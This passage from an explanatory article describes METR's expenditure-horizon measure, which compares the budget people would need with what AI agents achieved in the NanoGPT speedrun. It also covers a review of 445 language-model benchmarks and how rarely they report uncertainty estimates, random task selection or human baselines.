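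METR estimated how much work went into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. This gave a figure of about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

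Six AI models then worked on an already fast version, with budgets of up to $10,000 each, including computing time for experiments. METR retested their solutions many times because training times vary by chance. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Suppose an agent quickly finds a 1.3% speedup and then gets stuck. At $2,500 for each 1% speedup, people would need $3,250 to match it, so that is its horizon. With $10,000, people would achieve a 4% speedup, while the agent would still achieve only 1.3%. Raising the pass mark from 1% to 2% would make this agent look useless instead of capable, whereas the horizon shows the budget up to which it is worth paying for.

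The dollar figure depends heavily on the estimate of what a speedup costs in human effort, which METR calls highly uncertain. If a 1% speedup cost $5,000 in human effort, the agent's horizon would double to $6,500, though its speedup would still be 1.3%. Some of the agents' improvements were also too fragile to use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

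The measure doesn't cover people and AI working together, which is how most companies use AI. It also has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget. In its note, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score instead, which still works in that case. The results are already dated because, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

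Outside software, an expenditure horizon could work for problems such as cutting a warehouse's energy use or shortening delivery routes, where a number measures success and firms know what past improvements cost. It would be less useful for legal opinions, because no such number measures their quality.

### How often do benchmarks meet these standards?

The review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues shows how rare many of these practices were.

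| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Random choice of at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so even the first figure is less reassuring than it looks. Another 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that happened to be available.

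The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include GDPval or the other recent benchmarks of paid work, which may do better. Its percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52.

Several of the missing practices would take little work. Builders can calculate a margin of error from results they already have, and choosing tasks at random takes hardly more effort than choosing them by hand. Comparisons with people take much more work. Building a single financial model can take an expert eight hours or more, so if a benchmark has hundreds of such tasks, its builders may be able to pay for a human baseline on only some of them.
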